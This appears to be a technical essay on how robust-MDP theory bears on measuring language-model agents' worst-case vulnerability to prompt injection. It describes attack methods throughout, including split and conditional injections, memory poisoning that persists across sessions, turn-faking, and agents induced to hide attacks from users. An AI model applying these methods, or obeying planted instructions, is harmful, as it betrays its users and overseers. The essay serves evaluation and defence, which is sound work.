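Several researchers have looked for sets that keep some links between states and still allow efficient computation. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, worried that rectangular sets are too conservative when a few underlying factors drive all the transitions. In their *r-rectangular* sets, each row is a mixture of r factors:

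P(·|s, a) = u₁(s, a) w₁ + … + uᵣ(s, a) wᵣ

Each factor wᵢ is a probability distribution over next states. The weights u are known and fixed, and the adversary picks each factor from its own set, independently of the others. With r = 1 and a weight of 1, every row is the same, as in the left-right example. With a separate factor for each state-action pair, the model can reproduce any sa-rectangular set. Goh and coauthors had already used a factor model to describe how patients' health changes over time.

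This model allows efficient computation if the reward at each step does not depend on the next state. The adversary then has the same aim wherever a factor appears, which is to put the factor's probability on the next states with the lowest future returns, so a single choice of factors is worst for every row. In the left-right example, the reward does depend on the next state, and the adversary wants the shared factor to point right when the system is on the left and left when it is on the right.

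A standard way to remove such a dependence is to record the last move in the state and give the reward one step later. This does not help here because the rows from left and right would then lead to different recorded states, so they would no longer share a factor.

When the condition on rewards holds, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that an r-rectangular set gives every stationary policy the same worst-case return as its rectangular hull. An evaluator can then use the worst fixed environment to bound what an adaptive adversary can do. But the result also undermines the original reason for using r-rectangular sets. Goyal and Grand-Clément had reported numerical examples in which the policy designed for an r-rectangular set outperformed one designed for an s-rectangular set, in both worst-case and nominal reward. The two findings are compatible if the s-rectangular set in those experiments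 was wider than the hull of the r-rectangular set. Any benefit would then come from drawing a tighter set around the data, and the hull of that tighter set would have given the same worst-case returns.

### A limited number of deviations

Another compromise, Mannor and coauthors' *lightning does not strike twice* model, limits how often the adversary can interfere. The analyst specifies a nominal environment, which describes normal conditions, and a rectangular set of alternatives. The adversary may react to everything it sees, but it can depart from the nominal environment at most k times per episode.

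Suppose the nominal environment in the left-right example always sends the system left. A departure sends the system right, which loses one reward, and the nominal environment brings it back at the next step, which loses another. The adversary does the most harm by departing at every second step from the start, so k departures eliminate the first 2k rewards and leave a return of 10 × 0.9²ᵏ. This bound is 8.1 for one departure, 5.3 for three and 1.2 for ten, and it falls towards the hull's value of 0 as k grows.

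To compute such bounds in general, the analyst adds the number of departures so far to the state, which gives k + 1 copies of the original states. In each copy except the last, the adversary can either use the nominal row and stay in that copy, or use another row and move to the next copy. In the last copy, only the nominal rows remain. Grand-Clément explains that the results for sa-rectangular sets apply to this enlarged problem. The best policy may then depend on the count, so the analyst has to assume that the decision-maker can see each departure. This assumption is strong because the decision-maker can infer a departure for certain from the next state only if that state was impossible under the nominal environment. An evaluator of a fixed policy that ignores the count doesn't need this assumption, because only the adversary has to track the count.

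Mannor and coauthors later generalised the model to *k-rectangular* sets, for episodes of limited length in which the system visits each state at most once. The adversary's choices must together be consistent with at least one environment in the original set, so each choice can restrict its options in states the system has not yet reached. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of unvisited states, the earlier choices can leave at most k different sets of options. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because earlier choices do not restrict later ones. A limit of K departures gives k = K + 1, because earlier choices affect only the number of departures left, which ranges from 0 to K.

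The analyst again adds the adversary's remaining options to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k. The method is practical only when k is small. If the uncertainty set is a union of ten s-rectangular sets, the choices so far may be consistent with any nonempty subset of the ten, so k can be as high as 1,023.

The k-rectangular adversary is more constrained than the one that alternated between left and right. The alternating adversary could switch from one permitted environment to another at each step, while the k-rectangular adversary's choices over the whole episode must all fit a single permitted environment. An analyst therefore has to know how long the links between choices last before picking a model. For episodes of unlimited length, the k-rectangular model may not be an option, since Grand-Clément considers it unclear how to extend k-rectangularity to systems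 that return to the same states.

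## Which of these assumptions fail when a language model is deployed?

The theorem assumes a set of states, but a language model does not come with one, so whoever models the deployment has to choose it. Two natural choices for the state are the latest message the model has received and the whole transcript of what it has read and written since the episode began. This choice determines whether the model counts as a stationary policy and how much a "fixed" environment can do.

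### The latest message as the state

Suppose the state is defined as the latest message. An environment is then a table that gives the next message for every pair of message and response. A language model's response also depends on the earlier conversation, so under this definition the model is a policy with memory, and the theorem does not apply to it. The two-channel assistant that learned from its first task was also a policy with memory, and it did far worse against a schedule than in any fixed environment.

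Suppose a language model had no memory, so its response depended only on the latest message. Suppose also that the harm at each step depended only on that message and the response, and that the attacker could send any message at any time. The attacker could then do no better than repeat the single most harmful message. An evaluator who measured the failure rate of every message in a fresh conversation would therefore know the worst case for conversations of any length.

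Several experiments show that language models can perform well on a single turn without being robust over several. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested medical question answering with 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. It reports that manipulating a single prompt had only a modest effect on accuracy, while misleading information in follow-up turns reduced it markedly. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier benchmarks that high single-turn accuracy does not imply multi-turn robustness.

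*TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark of ability with no attacker involved, has the cleanest design. It compares a model's response at the end of a conversation with the same model's response to an equivalent single prompt. If only the latest request mattered, the two responses would be equally good on average. The results instead support treating conversational ability as separate from ability on single prompts.

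Comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attack success need more care, because part of the gap can come from how successes are counted. *TRACE* (2026) trains models on single-turn examples, tests them with seven kinds of multi-turn attack, and counts an attack as successful if any turn succeeds. This rule is sensible, since one success may be all the attacker needs. But under it, a model with no memory and a 5 per cent chance of failing on each turn, independently of the others, would fail in about 40 per cent of ten-turn conversations. A multi-turn success rate is evidence of memory only if it exceeds the rate that the same number of separate attempts would produce.

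*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims, and reports that prompts which are benign on their own become effective within a dialogue. This is harder to explain by the number of prompts alone, because the same prompts would have achieved nothing if sent separately. The size of the difference between single-turn and multi-turn results is less informative, because a separate program generated the single-turn attacks, so the comparison is partly between two attack methods.

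### The whole transcript as the state

If the state is the whole transcript, every condition of the theorem can hold. While the model's weights and settings stay the same, its response probabilities depend only on the transcript, so the policy is stationary. If the attacker may send any message after any transcript, the uncertainty set is rectangular. The number of steps taken can be read from the transcript, which removes the problem with deadlines.

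However, a fixed environment must now specify the next message for every series of responses the model might produce. An attacker who follows this complete plan of replies is an adaptive adversary, so the worst fixed environment and the worst adaptive adversary are the same and do equal harm. The theorem still holds, but it no longer saves the evaluator any work.

Suppose, for example, that there are three possible messages, two possible responses and ten steps. A *script* is a scheduled adversary: a list of ten messages written in advance. There are 3¹⁰ scripts, or 59,049, and an evaluator could run them all. A plan needs one opening message, one message for each of the two possible responses to it, one for each of the four possible pairs of responses, and so on up to 512 at the tenth step. That makes 1,023 choices with three options each, so there are 3¹⁰²³ plans, a number with 489 digits.

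Planning over histories involves the same growth. In *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, Massas and Indelman (2026) represent a decision problem as a tree with one node per history and let nature choose separately at each node. They note that this describes an adaptive adversary and that the tree grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Their method explores only part of the tree and bounds what the rest could contribute. It works when the unexplored part has little probability under every permitted environment. An attacker who can write any message can send one at the second step that the evaluator never sampled, and the bound then guarantees only the reward from the first step.

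A state between these two extremes might work better. Suppose a short summary of the transcript, together with the latest message, could be used to predict the probabilities of the model's responses, and the predictions were never off by more than 1 percentage point in total. Then a model that used only the summary and that message would behave identically to the real one for ten steps with probability at least 90 per cent, whatever the attacker did. The worst-case attack success rates of the two models would differ by at most 10 points, so the evaluator could apply the theorem to the simpler one. But the predictions must be this accurate for every transcript the attacker could bring about, including strange ones, so testing them on ordinary conversations is not enough.

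### When a script is enough

If the agent and its surroundings are deterministic, a script can do as much harm as the best plan. A given plan always produces the same conversation, so an attacker can record the messages they sent and replay them in order, and the agent will respond as it did before. The attacker has to know the conversation in advance, for example by rehearsing against a copy of the agent with the same task and documents.

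The argument fails when the agent acts randomly. Suppose the agent chooses between two equally likely options at each step, and the attack continues only if the attacker's next message fits the option chosen. A script of messages fixed in advance fits all of the first ten choices with probability 1/2¹⁰, or once in 1,024 runs. Even an evaluator who ran every possible script would conclude that the attack almost never works, but an adversary who sees each choice before sending the next message always succeeds.

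The gap between the best script and an attacker who watches the agent narrows if the agent is predictable. If the agent picks the same option 90 per cent of the time at each step, the best script succeeds in 35 per cent of runs, and at 99 per cent it succeeds in 90 per cent. Randomness in this example protects the agent only against scripts, so tests with scripts are a poor guide to the worst case.

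With language models, a text written in advance can implement part of a plan. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe *conditional* prompt injections, which request an action only if a condition holds, such as the user asking for a certain kind of task. The planted text never changes and its author may see nothing, but the agent checks the condition against the situation and does the branching itself. A collection of fixed documents can therefore contain reactive attacks, though a test finds them only if it also creates situations that meet their conditions. Chang and colleagues point out that some defences test an agent on a substitute task, and a conditional injection stays inactive if that task does not meet its condition.

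### Where the other assumptions go wrong

Even when the analyst treats the transcript as the state, they still have to decide what the attacker controls, what it sees and where the episode ends. The table lists common assumptions and which way each one biases the estimate when it is false. An estimate is too optimistic if the attacker can do more harm than the estimate allows for.

| Assumption | How it fails | The estimate is then | Basis |
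|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can alter every document | It controls only a few | Too pessimistic | Arithmetic |
| Each document does its harm separately | Harmless pieces combine | Too optimistic | Experiments |
| Nothing carries over between sessions | The agent stores memories | Too optimistic | Experiments |
| The attacker's options are known at the start | The agent's actions open up others | Too optimistic | A documented case |
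| The attacker sees a given amount | It sees more | Too optimistic | Definitions |
| The attacker sees a given amount | It sees less | Too pessimistic | Definitions |
| The attacker has one attempt | It tries again | Too optimistic | Arithmetic |

### Ten documents and a limited attacker

Suppose an agent reads ten documents for one task, and each document that an attacker controls has a 5 per cent chance of compromising the task. If the attacker controls all ten, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the attacker controls only one.

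A rectangular set permits the bad version of every document at once, so it gives 40 per cent in both cases. Like any bound from a rectangular hull, this one is safe but may be far too pessimistic. The analyst can tighten it by adding the number of altered documents to the adversary's state, as in the model with a limited number of deviations. The probability of a successful attack is then 14 per cent if the attacker can alter at most three documents and 23 per cent if the limit is five.

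The limit has to apply to the number of times the agent reads the attacker's text, not the number of documents the attacker controls. An attacker may control only one web page, but the agent may read it ten times. If each reading carries an independent 5 per cent risk, the total risk is again about 40 per cent.

The figure of 40 per cent also assumes that the ten outcomes are independent. If the same planted text works on one kind of task and never on the others, ten copies achieve no more than one, and the probability stays at 5 per cent. If no two documents work in the same case, the probability reaches 50 per cent. An evaluator who knows only the ten separate rates can't tell where in this range the true probability lies.

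### Harmless pieces that combine

The range from 5 to 50 per cent holds only if no document changes the effect of another. Suppose two messages are harmless on their own, but the agent always does something harmful when it reads the second after the first. Testing each message separately gives an attack success rate of 0 per cent, but an attacker who sends both in that order always succeeds. The evaluator cannot correct for this statistically, because the single-message results contain no sign of it. Testing pairs would reveal it, but 200 messages make 39,800 ordered pairs, and those tests could still miss an attack that needs three messages.

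A prompt injection can be split into pieces so that none contains the full instruction. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured an average success rate of 61.4 per cent across seven models for this kind of attack, compared with 32.8 per cent for one that stated the instruction in full. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so splitting the instruction may not explain the whole gap. The result still rules out the assumption that an agent is safe whenever each piece of its input is safe.

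Long-term memory allows the parts of an attack to accumulate over a longer period. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,227 test cases for agents that store records and retrieve them later. In some cases, a single record is openly harmful. In others, several records look plausible individually and do harm only when the agent retrieves them together. In the rest, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises. With no defence, the ten models tested gave the attacker's intended response in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. Checking each record for consistency before storage suppressed much of the openly harmful content but did not reliably stop the other two kinds.

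Gao and colleagues also propose a way to measure whether two records work together. They remove each record in turn, then both, and note how much the agent's response changes:

interaction = change without the first + change without the second − change without both

Suppose we score a change as 1 if the harmful response disappears and 0 if it remains. If the attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, and the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If either record is sufficient alone, removing just one changes nothing, and the interaction is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An investigator who removed only one record at a time would conclude that both records contribute in the first case and that neither does in the second.

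Chang and colleagues warn that defences which inspect or clean each input separately may also miss harm that appears only when inputs are combined. Checking whole transcripts would avoid this problem in principle, but the checker would have to recognise that the inputs are harmful together.

### Memory that outlives the session

Evaluators usually treat one session as one episode. If the agent keeps memories, two sessions with identical transcripts so far can continue differently because earlier sessions left different records. The session transcript is then no longer an adequate state, and the policy is again history-dependent.

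*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that starts each session by retrieving records that seem relevant to the user's request. When the session ends, the memory system updates its records based on what happened. The contents of memory, the user's request and the transcript so far determine what the agent will probably do next. An analyst can therefore restore stationarity by adding the contents of memory to the state, but a fixed environment must then specify what happens for every possible memory.

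To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues inserted attacker-written text once, into the result of one tool call, and did not intervene again. They ran 93 series of 3 to 35 sessions each with GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. They also used another model to optimise the text for each memory system, judging candidates by their effect on later tasks in a separate environment. The table shows how often the attacker achieved their goal in the session with the insertion, and how often they achieved it in at least one later session.

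| Memory system | Same session, original text | Same session, optimised text | Any later session, original text | Any later session, optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 19.4% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 4.3% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 9.7% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 24.7% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

With A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, optimisation made the text less effective in the first session and more effective afterwards. An evaluator who stopped after the first session would have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order. The evaluator might also have judged the agent with Graphiti close to safe, because the attack's success rate was 4.3 per cent in that session, though it later succeeded in 30 per cent of the series.

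The later columns cover many sessions, so extra opportunities could explain some of the difference. But the optimised attack was also stronger after storage when measured per task. In all five systems, the average later task was more likely to go wrong than the first one. In A-MEM, the rate rose from 19 per cent in the first session to 44 per cent of later tasks. With the original text, later tasks were on average less likely to go wrong than the first in every system.

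Four of the systems kept some version of the original text in nearly every run, but later sessions that retrieved it carried out the attacker's goal only about a quarter of the time. The agents also wrote new records that contained the planted content. After optimisation, more than 60 per cent of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved the planted content found at least one of these copies. This is the case where removing one record at a time changes nothing, because the copies would remain after the original was deleted.

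Memory can also erase the distinction between trusted and untrusted text. A system may restrict what an outside document can cause the agent to do, but later trust a rule that the agent copied from that document into its memory. Chang and colleagues describe a public demonstration against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which a document led the assistant to store a rule once the user had replied to an ordinary summary. The rule then affected later conversations. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that attackers could induce false memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that the assistants could use these memories after the original document was gone.

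*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) criticizes AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two established tests of prompt injection, for measuring an attack's effect only within the interaction where the attack appears. Tests that end with the session can't detect effects that emerge in later sessions.

### Options that the agent opens up

In a robust Markov decision process, the rows available to the adversary may differ from state to state. An agent that follows a link, installs a program or grants access to an account moves to a state where the attacker can do more. The theorem allows for this as long as the model includes those states and their rows. In practice, an evaluator often lists the attacker's options from the documents present at the start, before the agent has reached any of those states.

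Suppose a document is harmless in itself but leads the agent to open a linked page in 20 per cent of runs, and the page compromises the agent half the times it is opened. The real risk is 10 per cent. A test that replaces the linked page with an empty one would measure the risk as zero. A test that always shows the agent the harmful page would measure it as 50 per cent, which is too high because the agent usually doesn't open the link.

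Chang and colleagues include a demonstrated attack with this structure on Devin, a coding agent. One web page caused the agent to take a preparatory step and visit a second page, which supplied the rest of the attack. The demonstration shows that this route exists but does not estimate how often agents take it.

Sometimes the agent's actions reduce the attacker's options instead. An agent that asks the user before opening an unfamiliar page may never reach the states where the attacker is strong. A test that replays a recorded conversation misses this too, because the recording continues the same way whatever the agent does.

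### What the attacker can observe

Grand-Clément's three adversaries all have counterparts in deployment. The first moves before seeing the state, like someone who sends an email and waits. The second moves after seeing the state, like someone who chats with the agent directly and sees each response before writing the next message. The third moves after seeing the action too, like the operator of a web server, who can choose which page to return after receiving the agent's request, which is an action. An attacker in the operator's position could keep the return at zero even for the assistant that flips a new coin for every task.

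Most real attackers see only part of the transcript. The server's operator sees the request but not the user's instructions or the other documents, so assuming that this attacker sees the whole transcript is too pessimistic. In the example with ten random choices, an attacker who reads each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time succeeds in 35 per cent of runs, compared with one in 1,024 for the script and every run for an attacker who sees all the choices.

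Attackers also get information between episodes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, studied language models that grade other people's work, where the attacker is an author who wants a better grade. Each submission gets one verdict, so the author cannot react within the episode. The 15 attacks they compared differ in what the author knows. Eight alter the submission in a way fixed beforehand, without feedback from the judge, while others rely on the judge's verdicts, on output probabilities or on access to a model's weights.

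Standard attacks had limited effect on a judging service on Alibaba Cloud, but optimised attacks changed its scores. Information the attacker could gather before submitting mattered, even though the attacker could not react afterwards. This is evidence about what we call defence-aware search, but it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain from seeing the agent's responses within an episode.

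### Repeated attempts

An attack that succeeds with probability p in one session succeeds at least once in n independent sessions with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 2 per cent, 100 sessions give the attacker an 87 per cent chance. The script that had to guess ten random choices succeeds with probability 63 per cent if the attacker can run it 1,024 times. An attacker who can open new accounts or write to thousands of agents may therefore be likely to succeed at least once, even when the success rate per session is low.

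These figures assume that failures cost the attacker nothing. Suppose the defender notices each failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the attacker permanently. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

With p at 2 per cent, this comes to 17 per cent if the defender notices one failed attack in ten, and 4 per cent if the defender notices half of them. Two agents with the same attack success rate in a single session can therefore have very different worst cases, depending on how well their operators detect failed attacks. To capture this difference, the analyst has to treat the whole campaign as one episode and record in the state whether the attacker has been blocked.

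Attempts are independent only if the agent starts fresh each time and the reasons for failure vary. A deterministic agent that resists a message once will resist it every time in the same situation, so the attacker has to change the message or the situation. If the agent has memory, earlier sessions can make later attacks more or less likely to succeed.

One of Yang and colleagues' experiments shows the effect of this dependence, though their attacker acted only once. They gave the memory systems about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before the tasks began. With Memora, the attacker succeeded in only 5.32 per cent of later tasks, but at least once in 45.16 per cent of the series. If the risk had been the same and independent for every later task, up to about 68 per cent of the series would have been affected, given their average length. The successes must therefore have been concentrated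 in some of the series, and an evaluator would misjudge the risk for a series by using the single-task rate directly or by assuming independence. With Letta, the harmless history reduced later success to zero in these runs, but without it the planted text still affected about 15 per cent of tasks more than 30 sessions after insertion.

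## How do evaluators choose adversarial conditions?

An evaluator testing an agent for prompt injection must choose which texts to plant in the material the agent will read. Each planted text, together with the simulated inboxes, files and web pages around it, makes one environment. The simulated tools respond to the agent, but the attacker's text stays the same throughout the run. The uncertainty set contains an environment for every text the attacker could have planted, and the evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of these environments.

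Evaluators choose that part in five main ways:

| Procedure | Who writes the attack | What the writer knows about the target | Tries per test case | Minimum it approximates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The benchmark's designers | Nothing | Usually one | Worst on the tested list |
| Replay from a competition | Contestants who attacked earlier models | How those earlier models responded | One or several stored attacks | Worst on a tested list of stronger attacks |
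| Search against the target | A program, often a language model | Its responses to earlier tries | Tens to hundreds | Worst fixed environment |
| Trained attacker | A model with practice on similar targets | What worked in training, and often responses to earlier tries | Tens to hundreds, plus training | Worst fixed environment |
| Human testers | People | Its responses to earlier tries | As many as time allows | Worst fixed environment |

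In the designs described below, the attacker plants a text before each run and cannot change it after seeing how the agent responds. Trying more texts therefore brings the measured result closer to the agent's performance in the worst fixed environment, not to its performance against the worst adaptive adversary. Only a conditional injection, whose instructions depend on what the agent does, could react during a run.

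### Lists that designers write

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) uses three well-known prompt-injection benchmarks, which plant an attacker's instructions in content the agent reads. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, in which the attacker tries either to harm the user directly or to steal private data. AgentDojo puts the agent in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging environments and tests both whether it completes the user's task and whether the attacker succeeds. AgentDyn has longer tasks in shopping, software development and daily life. Some of its third-party content contains legitimate instructions, so an agent can't pass by ignoring every instruction it finds.

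A long list of test cases may still contain few kinds of attack. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's four environments give 949 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. One of AgentDojo's standard attacks is a template that presents the attacker's goal as an important note to be dealt with before the user's task. An evaluator who runs only this template tests one way of phrasing the attack across all 949 pairs.

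The choice of list can even reverse the ranking of two models. Dhouib and colleagues measured these attack success rates without any added defence:

| Model | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.0% | 39.5% | 53.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 26.7% | 11.7% | 17.6% |

This may be partly because Nemotron is less capable. Without an attack, it completes 48.5 per cent of AgentDojo's user tasks, compared with 84.5 per cent for Gemma, and an agent that often fails to act gives an attacker fewer opportunities. Differences in capability also complicate comparisons of defences. The PromptGuard 2 filter cut Gemma's attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5 to 16.1 per cent, but the share of user tasks Gemma completed under attack also fell, from 64.0 to 42.9 per cent.

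### Replaying attacks from a competition

The security company Gray Swan collects attacks through a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (IPI Arena). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a round in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each scenario supplied a conversation with one gap for the attacker's text. Participants saw the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. They could read the agent's response and try again with a new text, but the website hid the names of the models. In nearly all scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both took the action and hid the attack from the user in its final answer.

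Dziemian and colleagues report success rates per attempt from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2 per cent of all attempts, or 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 that participants chose to submit for judging. Both overall rates average over skilled and unskilled attackers, so neither estimates the worst case.

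Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability because participants knew more than most real attackers would. That knowledge makes the results a pessimistic forecast of ordinary attacks, but the best attack could still exceed them. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

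The organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, so that developers can replay them against new models. Every attack has succeeded against a real model, which makes the set a harder test than most hand-written lists. But contestants fitted the attacks to the weaknesses of earlier models, and a new model may have different ones. The organisers also give each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models, so a low success rate on replay could mean that the laboratory has trained its new model on some of them.

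Repeating the competition avoids both problems, because contestants can search for weaknesses in the new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

### Searching against the target

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, a program that automates this kind of search. A language model first writes one injection for each of 132 techniques in a published catalogue, such as imitating an error message or claiming authority. The program runs the target agent once with each injection. When an injection fails, the model diagnoses the failure from the transcript in a separate call, then writes a new version. The full search allows up to 529 attempts per scenario. The model is given the user's task and receives the result of each attack, but has no access to the target's weights or system prompt.

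Other attackers train by reinforcement learning before they attack the target, with a reward for each successful injection. *Climbing the Hill* trains its attacker against a series of increasingly robust models, and OpenAI's GPT-Red trains against models that are learning to resist it. Rewarding only success can make an attacker repeat whatever already works. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. Such an attacker may never find a worse environment that requires a different technique.

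These searches usually count a scenario as broken if any attempt succeeds, so hundreds of weak texts can produce a success by luck. An evaluator can check for this by rerunning the successful text several times. Damianakis and Psounis largely avoided the problem with one of their targets, Qwen3.6-35B, by making it always choose the most probable next word, so that rerunning the same text would gain little.

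A poor search for attacks can also be a weaker test than a well-chosen fixed list. Li and colleagues compared 15 attacks on AI judges, and the strongest and most transferable was a fixed template that combined several known tricks, even though seven of the others used some form of optimisation.

People can invent attacks that no catalogue contains, but their effort varies. Dziemian and colleagues think a small number of skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. Companies also employ specialists. Google describes teams that simulate attacks on its office products, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic uses expert testers and external competitions.

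### What the laboratories report

Damianakis and Psounis report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use the IPI Arena benchmark in their reports, and that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition. They cite the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, both from September 2026.

Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, show what such figures look like. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these success rates on the benchmark:

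| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 20.0% |

If the 15 attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed in every scenario, a success rate of 0.2 per cent per attempt would grow to 3.0 per cent over all 15, and a rate of 0.5 per cent would grow to 7.2 per cent. The reported figures are lower, even allowing for rounding, so the successes are probably concentrated in a few scenarios, where the risk is well above average. If the attempts are replayed from a stored set, they also don't adapt, whereas a real attacker could use each failure to improve the next attempt.

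The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample of similar scenarios, the same attacker's true average success rate could still be as high as 2.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The result sets no limit on the success rate of an attacker who uses a different method. PYMNTS reports another browser result from Anthropic, in which an adversary that adapts and combines known techniques succeeded 1 per cent of the time. The two results can't be compared directly unless we know that both tests used the same scenarios and number of attempts.

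Anthropic uses both replay of known attacks and adaptive tests of coding and computer use. In the Opus 5.5 card, as quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, the company warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Replay remains useful for comparing models, because each one faces the same attacks.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a set of adaptive attacks that run continuously against successive versions of Gemini. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* assumes, for one of its automated attacks, that the attacker sees the text the system produces but not the probabilities behind it.

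In the Gemini 4 Argon report, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios, but withstood an attacker limited to faking a turn in the conversation in only 36 per cent. The general attacker could also use that technique, so its strongest possible attack must be at least as effective. The general attacker's search must therefore have overstated the model's robustness by at least 24 percentage points.

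### Incremental worst-case search

Researchers in robust reinforcement learning have turned the search for bad conditions into a loop that also improves the policy. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, call their version incremental worst-case search. It works as follows:

1. Start a list with one environment. Compute the value of each action in each state of that environment, assuming the best possible play afterwards.
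2. For each state and action, take the lowest value over all environments on the list. The candidate policy chooses the action whose lowest value is highest.
3. Search the whole uncertainty set for the fixed environment in which the candidate does worst.
4. Compare the candidate's return in that environment with the value predicted in step 2. If they agree within a chosen tolerance, stop. Otherwise add the environment to the list, compute its action values, and go back to step 2.

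When the full uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, the stopping test works because it compares an upper and a lower bound on the best return any policy can guarantee. The prediction is an upper bound because it assumes perfect play in each listed environment. The candidate's worst return is a lower bound. If the two are equal, the candidate achieves the best guarantee. But if the search in step 3 misses the worst environment, the two numbers can be equal even when the candidate does not achieve that guarantee.

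The two-channel assistant illustrates the loop. Its attacker can doctor up to 30 per cent of emails and 10 per cent of chat messages. The first environment has no attacks, and the assistant breaks the tie between channels by choosing email.

| Round | Environment just added | Candidate policy | Predicted return | Worst return found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No attacks | Always email | 4.74 | 3.32 |
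| 2 | 30% of emails doctored | Always chat | 4.74 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 10% of chat messages doctored | Always chat | 4.65 | 4.26 |
| 4 | Both | Always chat | 4.26 | 4.26 |

By round 2, the candidate is the best policy, but the prediction is too high. Every environment on the list so far leaves at least one channel clean, and each calculation is done as if the assistant will use the clean channel for later tasks. The prediction becomes correct only in round 4, when the list includes the environment with both channels under attack. For a policy that always opens chat, this environment is no worse than the one added in round 3. If the search returned the round 3 environment again, the list would stop growing and the test would never pass.

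This example illustrates a warning from Zouitine and colleagues. Even if the full uncertainty set is sa-rectangular, the growing list of environments is not, so fixed and adaptive adversaries need not be equivalent on the list. The predicted values never rise as the list grows, so they always converge, but they may not converge to the correct ones. The rectangular hull of the first three environments contains the missing combination. An evaluator's collection of past attacks can have the same gap if each attack uses only one channel.

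Zouitine and colleagues tested their method on 11 simulated robot tasks in which friction, mass and sometimes a third property could vary. They scored each method by its worst return on a grid of fixed environments, using a scale where ordinary training is 0 and M2TD3, a leading robust method, is 1. Their method averaged 1.88, or 2.04 with a grid search in step 3. The grid-search version had the best score on seven of the 11 tasks, but its average would be 1.22 without two hopping-robot tasks, where it scored 6.52 and 4.94. The method did worse than M2TD3 on both tasks with a four-legged robot.

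On a task in which a humanoid robot stands up, four of ten runs stopped too early because the search returned an environment already on the list. These runs ended with a worst return of 5.67 (in units of 10,000), compared with 6.88 to 7.46 for the other six. Zouitine and colleagues also note that friction and mass do not form a rectangular set in these simulations, because the same value applies in every state. The scores therefore measure robustness to fixed friction and mass, and the theorem does not justify extending them to properties that change during an episode.

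Developers of language models use a similar loop when they train on the attacks that testers find, then test again. But this training can make the model more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis describe a study in which training on attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7 to 30.7 per cent. They also cite Anthropic's finding that training early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to obey instructions planted in text pasted by a user. Testers therefore have to search the whole set again after each round of training, as in step 3.

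### Which adversary should a test assume?

Zouitine and colleagues agree with Iyengar that, in many applications, the conditions are unknown but do not change during an episode. Their example is an aircraft controller that must work for different geometries, masses and weather.

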